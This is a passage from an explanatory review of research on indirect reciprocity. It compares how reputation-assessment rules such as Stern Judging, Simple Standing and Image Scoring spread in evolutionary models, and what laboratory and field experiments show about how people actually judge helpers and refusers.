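In most of the models so far, the researchers fixed the assessment rule and asked how people would act under it. But people can also change how they judge, by copying others who judge differently and do better. A rule that works well once everyone follows it may therefore fail to spread, or people may abandon it after it has spread.

The spread of rules is harder to model because someone who switches rules uses the new one to decide whom to help, while others still judge them by the old one. Suppose everyone uses Simple Standing except Eve, who has switched to Stern Judging. Ann helps Bob, who is bad. The others still think Ann is good, but Eve labels her bad and later refuses to help her. Eve considers her refusal justified, but the others think she refused a good person, so they label her bad and refuse to help her in turn.

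Models that give each person one public reputation leave this problem out, because an individual's private verdict would never count. With two rules in use, a model needs two verdicts on each person, one under each rule, which gives four combinations. With all 16 rules up to second order, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations.

### Tribes with one rule each

One way around the problem is to let whole groups compete, each with a single rule. In *Stern-Judging*, Jorge Pacheco, Francisco Santos and Fabio Chalub simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe started with a random third-order assessment rule and shared its reputations publicly. Within a tribe, people copied the action rules of members who earned more. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's, one label at a time. A few of the winner's members also replaced members of the losing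 tribe.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b and recorded which labels the tribes ended up with. A label counted as the winner if it had almost completely displaced the opposite label (98% or more) in over half of the runs. The winning labels were those of Stern Judging. This test treats the eight labels separately, so it doesn't show how often the complete rule won. If each label displaced its opposite in 90% of runs, independently of the others, all eight would do so together in only 43% of runs.

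The outcome did not depend on how conflicts were decided. In one version, the tribe with the higher average payoff won. In another, each tribe held out for a random time whose average equaled its payoff, so a tribe with twice its rival's payoff won two times out of three. Without migration, however, some tribes got stuck with uncooperative action rules.

Stern Judging probably won because migration and random change kept introducing new action rules into every tribe, including unconditional helping, which Stern Judging removes faster than Simple Standing does. The simulation shows which rule makes a tribe successful, but not whether individuals would choose it, because everyone in a tribe had to judge by the same rule.

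### Two rules in one population

*The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sigmund, 2010) models a large population in which individuals choose their strategies by imitating those who earn more. Some always cooperate (ALLC), some always defect (ALLD), and the rest are discriminators, who judge others by Simple Standing, Stern Judging or Image Scoring. Everyone sees every act correctly, and the only errors are failed attempts to help, so two people can disagree about someone's reputation only if they use different rules.

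Simple Standing and Stern Judging assign different reputations only when someone helps a bad recipient. ALLC players do this regularly, and players who use Stern Judging consider them bad for it. As long as there are ALLC players, those who use Stern Judging earn more than those who use Simple Standing whenever Stern Judging is at least as common.

Stern Judging players have a small advantage over Simple Standing players in a population with 10% ALLC players, equal numbers of the two kinds of discriminator, b = 5, c = 1 and 2% of attempts to help failing. By Uchida and Sigmund's equations, Simple Standing players think well of 97.3% of Stern Judging players, while Stern Judging players think well of 97.0% of Simple Standing players. Stern Judging players also help slightly fewer people overall. Together these differences raise their payoff by about 0.012 per round relative to Simple Standing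 players. With 10% ALLC players, Stern Judging spreads relative to Simple Standing if it makes up more than about 36% of the discriminators.

ALLC players earn less than either kind of discriminator, so they die out. After that, the two kinds of discriminator agree on every player's reputation and earn the same, and their proportions stop changing. In the example, Stern Judging grows only from 50% to about 55% of the discriminators before this happens. Image Scoring does worse because both ALLC and Stern Judging players can invade it. It survives only alongside defectors, in populations where nobody helps.

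The result depends on everyone seeing every act correctly. If people misread acts independently, those who use Stern Judging stop agreeing even with one another, as earlier sections showed.

### Copying a whole rule or one label at a time

*A Theoretical Approach to Norm Ecosystems* (Uchida, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) extended this method to all 16 rules up to second order. In its model, everyone helps the people they consider good, nobody makes errors, and everyone starts with a good reputation. The paper compared two ways of learning, with b = 7 and c = 1. People either copy another person's whole rule, as in the replicator equation, or copy each of the rule's four labels from one of two successful people at random, as in a genetic algorithm.

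Both ways of learning could lead to cooperation, but cooperation declined at first as people who label everyone bad, and so never help, spread along with users of Shunning. Stern Judging then displaced them, and cooperation rose. In an earlier simulation that Uchida and colleagues cite, cooperation did not evolve without Stern Judging.

After that, the outcome depended on what people copied. When people copied whole rules, Stern Judging kept its majority, followed by Simple Standing and Image Scoring. When they copied labels separately, Stern Judging died out once cooperation was established, and most people ended up labelling everyone good.

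To find out why, Uchida and colleagues changed the genetic algorithm so that people copied one person's whole rule, and Stern Judging kept its majority. When they changed the replicator equation so that people learned each label separately, Stern Judging died out again. The outcome therefore depends on whether people copy complete rules.

Copying labels separately breaks up rules whose labels work only in combination. Someone who learns from one user of Stern Judging and one user of Image Scoring is equally likely to end up with Stern Judging, Image Scoring, Simple Standing or Shunning. The learner therefore has a 50% chance of adopting a rule that neither of them uses, including a 25% chance of adopting Shunning, which does badly.

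A rule counted as successful if a large share of the population used it after cooperation had risen. The published runs are typical cases in which cooperation rose, but from other starting mixtures it never did. Stern Judging spread without competition between tribes, since the model had no groups. Image Scoring's survival is less informative, because the model left out the errors that usually undermine that rule and random changes kept reintroducing every rule.

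### Rules that survive private opinions

When each person sees different acts, even people with the same rule can disagree about someone's reputation. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested all 256 third-order rules, along with always cooperating (ALLC) and always defecting (ALLD), in a large population with no groups where only a few people see each act. A rule succeeds if no single newcomer with any other rule can earn more.

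Without errors, 15 cooperative rules pass for at least some sizes of benefit, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions are good at the start. Under all 15, a good person who helps stays good, even if the recipient is bad. This excludes the half of the leading eight that condemn such help, including Stern Judging.

Only four of the 15 assessment rules are stable whenever b is greater than c, including those of L1, Simple Standing and L4. The Staying rule narrowly fails because, without errors, the share of good opinions does not change, so a population that begins in disagreement never reaches full cooperation.

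Under some of the 15 rules, observers barely change their opinion of a defector, so defectors keep their initial reputation. If a share h of opinions is good at the start, a lone defector earns hb, while everyone else earns b − c. Such a rule therefore keeps defectors out only if b/c exceeds 1/(1 − h). This threshold is 2 when half of opinions start out good, and 10 when 90% do.

With errors, none of the 15 remains stable, and ALLD is the only strategy that no newcomer can invade. This agrees with the later proof, described above, that discriminating does not pay when opinions are independent. The test is strict, since a rule fails if any newcomer earns even slightly more. In a finite population, chance can outweigh such small differences, and Perret and colleagues suggest that some of the cooperative rules could still be common.

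### Groups that agree among themselves

People often share opinions within their own group but not with other groups. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, divided a population into "gossip groups". Members of a group have the same rule and the same opinion of everyone, but they also play with people from other groups. People can switch to a group whose members earn more and adopt its rule. A group succeeds if it takes over the population.

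When two groups of discriminators compete, the outcome usually depends on their starting sizes. Each group has a critical share above which it grows and below which it shrinks. To find out which group has the advantage, Kessinger and colleagues start with two groups of equal size. Let g₁₂ be the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and define g₁₁, g₂₁ and g₂₂ in the same way. Group 1 grows if

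(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0

The first term compares how well each group treats its own members. The second term compares what each group receives from the other, and it has the larger weight, b + c, because one-sided help adds b to the recipient's group and takes c from the donor's.

With b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, and assuming that the groups judge each donor on separately chosen acts, the equations show that a group using Stern Judging and a group using Simple Standing each think well of about 96% of their own members. But the Simple Standing group thinks well of 83% of the Stern Judging group, while the Stern Judging group thinks well of only 74% of the Simple Standing group. Nearly all of Stern Judging's advantage comes from this difference.

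By the same equations, Stern Judging can take over from Simple Standing if more than about 36% of the population starts with it. It needs about 25% to take over from Shunning, and it can take over from Image Scoring from any starting share. A very small group of Stern Judging users fails among Simple Standing users because it thinks well of only half the population. Its members refuse to help the other half, and most people who see this condemn them for it.

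Kessinger and colleagues found that Stern Judging competes even better when people mostly interact within their own group. But if people cannot switch groups, dividing a population into more groups increases disagreement, which can destabilise cooperation even when all the groups use the same rule.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* applies this model to groups that share a natural resource. When the resource stays scarce, refusing to help does harm, so groups that think well of more people lose less, and lenient rules can do well. When the resource recovers or declines depending on how people behave, only rules that discriminate strictly remain viable.

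### Two thousand norms at once

All of these studies limit the competition in some way. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let every third-order norm compete with every other. The 4,096 norms reduce to 2,080 because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a norm does not change how people behave. Testing each norm against every other in a population of 50 took more than half a billion simulations on a supercomputer. Opinions were private, but everyone saw every act. Murase and Hilbe measured success by the average rate of cooperation over the long run.

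In one mixed population with b = 5 and 1% of labels wrong, the second-order norms produced almost no cooperation. With all third-order norms available, cooperation was still below 20%, even though L1, Simple Standing and several other leading-eight norms were among the most common.

Simple Standing sustains high cooperation, and other researchers had found it evolutionarily stable. But unlike L1, it almost never replaces ALLD, because it gives good reputations to defectors who refuse to help one another. In the full competition, it can spread indirectly, by replacing L2 or by drifting into populations of L1 or Staying.

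Cooperation still collapses because players who always cooperate (ALLC) drift in, and players who always defect (ALLD) then replace them. Adding more norms creates more of these indirect routes, both into and out of cooperation.

Murase and Hilbe next divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their group and usually copied other members, but occasionally copied an outsider. With third-order norms, cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates. With second-order norms, it mostly stayed below 50%. This comparison may exaggerate the value of complex rules, because people always defect under 10 of the 36 second-order norms, compared with 136 of the 2,080 third-order norms. New norms appear at random, so those that lead to constant defection appear about four times as often in the second-order set.

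Dividing a population into many groups protects cooperation because the groups do not all drift in the same direction at once. A few groups of defectors always remain, which stops unconditional cooperators (ALLC) from taking over everywhere. This protection fails if there are only a few groups.

In Murase and Hilbe's model, the most successful norm was usually L1, which always approves of helping and condemns refusing unless a good person refuses a bad one. In the model of Kessinger and colleagues, it was Stern Judging. Murase and Hilbe attribute the difference to how the groups work. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, gossip brings the opinions of a group's members into agreement, which Stern Judging needs. In Murase and Hilbe's model, the groups of 50 only limit whom people play with and copy, so members can still disagree, and L1 works much better than Stern Judging when they do.

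### Free to report anything

Shared reputations usually depend on individual reports, as on a trading website. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019), 50 agents each had one public reputation, but every agent chose how to report on its partners. An agent could combine any of the 16 reporting rules with any of four action rules. With b/c = 5, free reporting produced about 3% of the long-run cooperation that the best imposed rule achieves. It reached 7% in the smallest populations tested.

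Agents gain almost nothing personally from reporting well, because their reports affect how others are treated, while their own reputations depend on what others report. A discriminator who reports carelessly therefore earns about as much as one who reports by Stern Judging. Careless reporting can then take over by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 50 for each newcomer who reports carelessly. Once it does, reputations no longer distinguish helpers from defectors, and defectors invade.

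Xu and colleagues could restore cooperation only by limiting the choice of reporting rules.

| Reporting rules allowed | Cooperation, as a share of the best imposed rule |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing | 85% |
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Shunning | 46% |
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Image Scoring | 36% |
| Stern Judging, Image Scoring | 36% |
| Simple Standing, Shunning | 33% |
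| All 16 | About 3% |

Stern Judging and Simple Standing work well together because they differ only in how they label someone who helps a bad person. Such similarity is not enough by itself, since Simple Standing and Image Scoring also differ in only one label, and allowing just those two produced less than a quarter of the cooperation seen under the best imposed rule. This model had no groups, and Xu and colleagues suggest that group structure, repeated dealings between the same people, or policing of reports might be needed to sustain cooperation.

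### How long does a change of rule take?

None of these studies gives a figure for how long cooperation takes to develop. The tribal simulations in *Stern-Judging* ran for 9,000 generations before the researchers recorded the results, and the type of conflict affected how quickly the tribes converged. Uchida and colleagues plot cooperation over time, but their two ways of learning use different mutation rates and formulas for choosing role models, so the curves do not show which is faster. In a typical run by Murase and Hilbe, most groups defect at first and then gradually switch to L1. Later changes among L1, Simple Standing and Staying take much longer because these norms yield nearly equal payoffs.

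With the same benefits and costs as before, the payoff equations allow one comparison of how fast Stern Judging spreads against Simple Standing. With gossip groups, it grows from 50% to 90% in about 6 of the replicator equation's time units. In Uchida and Sigmund's mixed population, it gains about five percentage points in nearly 40 units and then stops growing. Stern Judging has a larger advantage with gossip groups because they disagree much more.

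That disagreement can also reduce cooperation while one good rule replaces another. People help in about 94% of encounters when everyone uses the same rule, whichever of the two it is, and shares one set of opinions, but in about 86% when the population is evenly split between the two gossip groups.

### Why the most cooperative rule may not spread

When people copy success, a rule spreads if its users earn more than other people do, given how many people currently use it. Raising total cooperation does not by itself help a rule spread, because people compare themselves with others in the same population and cannot see what everyone would earn if everyone changed rules.

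A good rule may also benefit people who do not use it as much as those who do. Accurate reporting is the clearest case, because careless reporters benefit from it as much as careful ones. Competition between groups changes this, because a cooperative group keeps much of the benefit and other groups may copy it. This helps explain why cooperation did so much better in Murase and Hilbe's divided population than in their mixed one.

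But even competition between groups can favour the worse rule. Suppose 80% of people belong to a gossip group that uses Shunning and 20% to one that uses Stern Judging, with the same costs and error rates as before. If everyone used Stern Judging, people would help in about 94% of encounters, compared with about a third under Shunning. But the Stern Judging group is below its critical share of about 25%. Its members earn about 0.74 per round while the Shunning group's members earn 0.88, so people keep switching to Shunning until everyone uses it.

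## What do experiments with people show?

In the models, people adopt whichever rule earns the highest payoff, whereas participants in an experiment already have habits of judging others. Researchers infer these habits from whom participants help or how they rate other people's actions. In most of these experiments, strangers play the donation game for real money.

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) put Swiss students into eight groups of ten. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times. Helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. The players used pseudonyms and knew that the people they helped could not repay them. Before deciding, donors saw every choice the recipient had made so far. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had better records on average than those who got nothing.

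People therefore help those who have helped others. But this result cannot show whether they judge by Image Scoring or by Simple Standing, because someone who usually helps has a good reputation under both rules. To tell the rules apart, an experiment must include people who have refused to help someone with a bad reputation.

### Image Scoring against Simple Standing

In 2001, Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an experiment designed to create donors who had good reason to refuse someone help. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes how they formed 23 groups of six participants and added to each a seventh player, secretly instructed never to help. Under both rules, donors should refuse this player, but Image Scoring counts the refusal against them, while Simple Standing excuses it.

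Other players refused these donors almost as often as Image Scoring predicts, and much more often than Simple Standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this. After refusing the seventh player, they refused other people less often, which would be pointless if everyone excused that refusal. In 12 of the groups, players were also told whom the recipient had previously refused or helped. This made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had already watched all the earlier encounters.

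Milinski suggests that people use Image Scoring because it works with incomplete information. To know whether Ann was right to refuse Bob, an observer must know whether Bob was bad. If Bob's reputation rests on one refusal, the observer must also know whether that refusal was justified, and so on. One missing encounter can make the question unanswerable. Under Image Scoring, if Ann has helped 15 more times than she has refused, missing a few encounters hardly changes her score. The theoretical objection that donors lose by refusing bad people still stands.

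Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, made the information easier to use by limiting it to one step. In their experiment, 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors saw what their current recipient had done in their last turn as donor, and what the recipient in that turn had last done. These donors helped at the following rates.

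| What the recipient last did | Helping cost $0.25 | Helping cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

Donors gave some weight to the context, but more to the action itself. Under Simple Standing, the first three rows would be equal. Under Stern Judging, people who had refused a refuser would receive more help than those who had helped one, but in the experiment they received less. The evidence that donors excused justified refusals is weak, because the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant at either cost. At the lower cost, few people refused, so those two rows are based on fewer than 20 encounters.

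### Who asks for the context?

People may ignore the context of a refusal because they don't care about it, or because it takes effort to use. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) separated these explanations by letting donors decide whether to look at the context. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors always saw the recipient's last three choices. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these choices to see the record the recipient had seen when making it. Looking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six, compared with 200 points for helping.

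Donors requested information in about a third of the decisions where they could. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost points. Donors also made requests more often when the recipient had a mixed record.

What donors saw then affected whether they helped. Swakman and colleagues estimated by regression that when donors saw a refusal, the recipient's odds of receiving help were about 16 times higher if the person refused had three refusals on record than if that person had three acts of help. When donors saw an act of help, the recipient's odds were only about 2.8 times higher if the person helped had a perfect record than if that person had never helped.

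These averages describe donors who had chosen to look. When Swakman and colleagues classified participants individually, the most common type considered only whether the recipient had helped. A substantial minority also responded to the context. All but one of them rewarded people for refusing to help those who had not helped, as Simple Standing and Stern Judging both do. Only one participant clearly rewarded people for directing their help towards helpers, which is the part of Stern Judging that Simple Standing lacks.

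### Complete strategies

In an ordinary experiment, many participants never meet every kind of recipient, so their full strategy remains unknown. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (*The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, 2019) asked 168 people whether they would help each of the four kinds of recipient that Bolton and colleagues had distinguished. Helping gave the recipient 25 tokens and cost the donor 5 or 10. Participants stated their strategies in periods 5 and 11 and played normally in the other nine. The table shows how many people chose each strategy in period 11, with 84 participants at each cost.

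| Strategy | Rule it resembles | Cost of 5 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | ALLC | 23 | 25 |
| Refuse anyone who refused | Image Scoring | 21 | 25 |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | Simple Standing | 11 | 5 |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | None of the five | 13 | 6 |
| Help only those who helped a helper | Shunning | 8 | 2 |
| Help those who helped a helper or refused a refuser | Stern Judging | 1 | 0 |
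| Help nobody | ALLD | 6 | 12 |
| Any other strategy | None of the five | 1 | 9 |

Only one participant in 168 chose the strategy closest to Stern Judging, the rule that performs best in many models with public assessment. The strategies match the assessment rules only approximately, because participants saw the last action of the recipient's earlier partner but not that partner's reputation.

Simple Standing did little better. Sixteen people chose the strategy that resembles it, while 19 chose the reverse, refusing only those whose own refusal was justified. So on average, participants treated justified and unjustified refusers about equally. Those who chose the strategy resembling Simple Standing tended to score higher on a short test of whether people check their first, intuitive answer. This fits the idea that taking context into account requires some effort.

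Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted a mixture of strategies, because in their model of all 16 possible strategies, with occasional errors, no strategy can sustain cooperation by itself. When b/c is between roughly 2 and 5, the stable cooperative population contains the first four strategies in the table. Three of these keep defectors out by refusing to help some or all of those who have refused to help others. In the experiment, between 73% and 85% of participants chose one of the four, depending on the cost and the period.

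The model's prediction is less specific than it seems. All four strategies help anyone who helped last time, and together they cover every possible way of treating people who refused. The high figure therefore mainly shows that most people always help helpers. This is good evidence against Shunning and Stern Judging, which both require donors to refuse some helpers, but it reveals little about how people judge refusals.

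The model also predicted how the mixture would change with the cost of helping, and three of the four predicted changes appeared. It did not predict the unconditional defectors, who were too common and too consistent to be explained by mistakes.

### How do people rate a justified refusal?

A donor's choice reflects both their opinion of the recipient and their wish to keep the money, while ratings measure only the opinion. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three online experiments in Japan with 200 people each. The first describes a restaurant worker who asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker is either hard-working and popular, or often absent for selfish reasons. The second describes a neighbour who asks for personal advice. The third describes a donation game in which the recipient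 has donated in either all or none of their last five turns.

Participants used three five-point scales to rate the person who agreed or refused, so the total could range from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table shows the median ratings implied by the regression results.

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
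| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

In all three experiments, the median rating for refusing to help a bad recipient was the midpoint of the scale. The ratings formed a single cluster in the middle. If some participants had used Image Scoring and others Simple Standing, there would have been one cluster near the bottom and another near the top. Participants approved of helping a bad person almost as much as helping a good one, which again counts against Stern Judging and Shunning.

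A neutral rating could mean that participants left the donor's reputation as it was, or that they did not know what to think. The later experiment with 18 scenarios, described earlier for its gradual reputations, suggests the first explanation. Yamamoto and colleagues gave the donor a good, bad or neutral reputation beforehand and had each participant rate only one scenario. Participants still rated good donors as good and bad donors as bad after the donors refused to help a bad recipient. If participants had been unable to decide, they would have rated all of these donors as neutral.

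With two labels, this way of judging matches L1 of the leading eight. Staying comes close, but it leaves a donor's reputation unchanged after they help a bad person, whereas participants approved of such help. L1 did well in some models of private assessment, including Murase and Hilbe's model of competition between groups. But L1 also includes an action rule, under which a bad donor should help even a bad recipient, and ratings cannot show whether people follow that rule.

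Neutral opinions may also explain some of the earlier results. If Ann's reputation stays the same after she refuses Bob while someone else's improves through helping, she falls behind, much as she would under Image Scoring. This could be why players in the 2001 experiment refused people who had turned away the seventh player. Neutral opinions could also be why participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues split so evenly over justified refusals. People with no strong opinion still had to choose between helping and refusing, and their choices could look like different moral rules.

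People seem to use Image Scoring, even though it is unstable in most theoretical models. Tanabe and colleagues built their model partly to explain this. Their model includes a neutral reputation level, and Image Scoring can sustain cooperation in it.

### How does cooperation change over the rounds?

Bolton and colleagues also tested how strongly cooperation depends on the information available. The table shows how often donors helped over all 14 rounds. The middle row is an estimate based on how often donors helped recipients who had last helped and those who had last refused.

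| What donors knew about the recipient | Helping cost $0.25 | Helping cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
| Their last action | About 65% | About 35% |
| Their last action and its context | 86% | 46% |

When helping cost little, most people helped even strangers they knew nothing about, so information could do little to raise cooperation. When helping cost more, each extra piece of information raised cooperation. Showing donors the context raised cooperation at both costs, even though donors did not clearly excuse justified refusals. It mainly increased the help given to people who had helped others. At the higher cost, donors helped these people 60% of the time when the context was visible, compared with 43% when it was not.

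The next table shows cooperation over time in the groups that could see the context. Donors had no information in the first round, saw the recipient's last action in the second, and saw its context from the third round on. Gaudeul and colleagues calculated the figures for both experiments. The later-round figures for their own experiment exclude the two rounds in which participants stated complete strategies.

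| Experiment | b/c | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues | 5 | 81% | 75% | 88% |
| Bolton and colleagues | 1.7 | 63% | 56% | 43% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 5 | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 2.5 | 67% | 71% | 67% |

Cooperation stayed high when the benefit was at least 2.5 times the cost, and fell by about a third when the benefit was 1.7 times the cost. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, each figure for the first two rounds comes from only 16 decisions, so small changes in those figures mean little.

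In these groups, between 63% and 81% of donors already helped in the first round, before anyone had a reputation. The experiments therefore show whether reputation can maintain cooperation, but they do not test the invasion threshold, which matters when most people defect.

An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues provides some evidence for the common assumption that reputations settle before strategies change, at least when observers look back only one or two steps. In their model, the shares of the four kinds of recipient come close to their steady levels within three or four rounds, and the experiment also showed fast convergence. People changed their strategies more slowly, with about two thirds choosing the same strategy in period 11 as in period 5.

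Swakman and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, with 100 rounds and a benefit only 1.25 times the cost. People helped 60% of the time when they could check the context for free, 51% when they had to pay, and 48% when it was unavailable. These averages do not differ significantly, but cooperation declined over the rounds when people had to pay for the context or could not see it, while with free access it held up until the final rounds. Information about context may therefore do more to prevent a decline than to raise cooperation at the start.

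Cooperation can fall quickly once reputation stops mattering. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, players knew when the game would end, and 10 of the 12 sessions had their lowest rate of helping in the last round. Milinski describes a similar drop in a public goods game, where each member of a group of six could contribute to a shared pot. While rounds of this game alternated with rounds of the donation game, contributions stayed at their high starting level, because donors tended to refuse to help people who had not contributed. After round 16, the researchers told some groups that no more donation games would follow, and contributions collapsed within the four remaining rounds.

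In a related experiment, players used two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over to the donation game. They contributed much more under that one, whichever name they used first. So their behaviour changed as soon as the value of a good reputation changed, without one strategy having to replace another by imitation.

### Outside the laboratory

van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether reputation works in the same way on a website where members offer each other free services. They created member profiles that differed only in how often the member had served others, then sent requests from these profiles to people around the world. Members were more likely to grant a request from someone with a history of helping. This is direct evidence that strangers reward helpers, though the profiles were not designed to test how people judge a justified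 refusal.

In *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), Erez Yoeli and colleagues worked with a utility company and 2,413 of its customers to compare public with anonymous sign-up for one of the company's programmes. Customers were more likely to sign up when sign-up was public. The result shows that people cooperate more when others can see them, but it does not show that anyone later helped those who had signed up.

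*Helping in humans and other animals*, a review, argues that concern for reputation is not enough to demonstrate indirect reciprocity, because people with good reputations must also receive voluntary help from others. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, which combined the results of many studies, found that being observed had a small positive effect on prosocial behavior, though the effect varied considerably with the circumstances.

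### Shared facts and private opinions

The laboratory experiments fall between public and private assessment. In the experiments by Bolton, Swakman, Gaudeul and their colleagues, the computer gave donors an accurate record of what the recipient had done, but donors decided for themselves what the record meant. They could disagree because they judged by different rules, as in Uchida and Sigmund's model, but not because one of them had misperceived an action. This prevented the spread of mistaken opinions that makes Stern Judging fail under private assessment.

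A direct test would give some groups a common rating of each person and have others rely on what each member saw or heard. Of the experiments described here, those on gossip and rating systems come closest. Milinski reports that gossip from several people can spread a reputation fairly reliably, and that it strongly influenced whom people trusted with money. In *Less sensitive reputation spurs cooperation*, Greiff and Paetzel (2016) compared two noisy reputation systems in a repeated public goods game between strangers and found more cooperation under the less sensitive one. This fits the theoretical result that cooperation can be protected by scores that change little after one mistake, but both systems supplied the ratings from outside.

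The same three laboratory designs cannot test recipient image scoring either, because donors never saw how others had treated the recipient. Bolton and colleagues did find that donors who had received help in their last turn as recipient helped 71% of the time, while those who had been refused helped 33% of the time. But this finding concerns how people behave after being helped, and Tham wants experiments to test how onlookers judge people who have been helped.

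### From rounds to generations

An experiment that follows the same people for 11 or even 100 rounds can show which rules they bring with them and how they respond to incentives, but not whether those rules would survive many generations of imitation. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants learned their earnings only at the end, and only for one randomly chosen period, so they could not copy whoever was doing best. The stability of their strategies therefore doesn't show whether payoffs would have favoured them.

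Earnings can still indicate whether imitation would increase or reduce helping. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, players earned on average 2.65 times what they would have earned if nobody had helped. Within every treatment, however, players who gave more gifts earned less. A gift cost 50 cents, but each additional one reduced the giver's total earnings by only about 9 cents on average, because reputation returned about four fifths of the cost. If later players had copied the highest earners, helping would probably have declined, though slowly. These averages combine gifts to helpers with gifts to refusers, so players who chose their recipients carefully may have done better than those who simply gave less.
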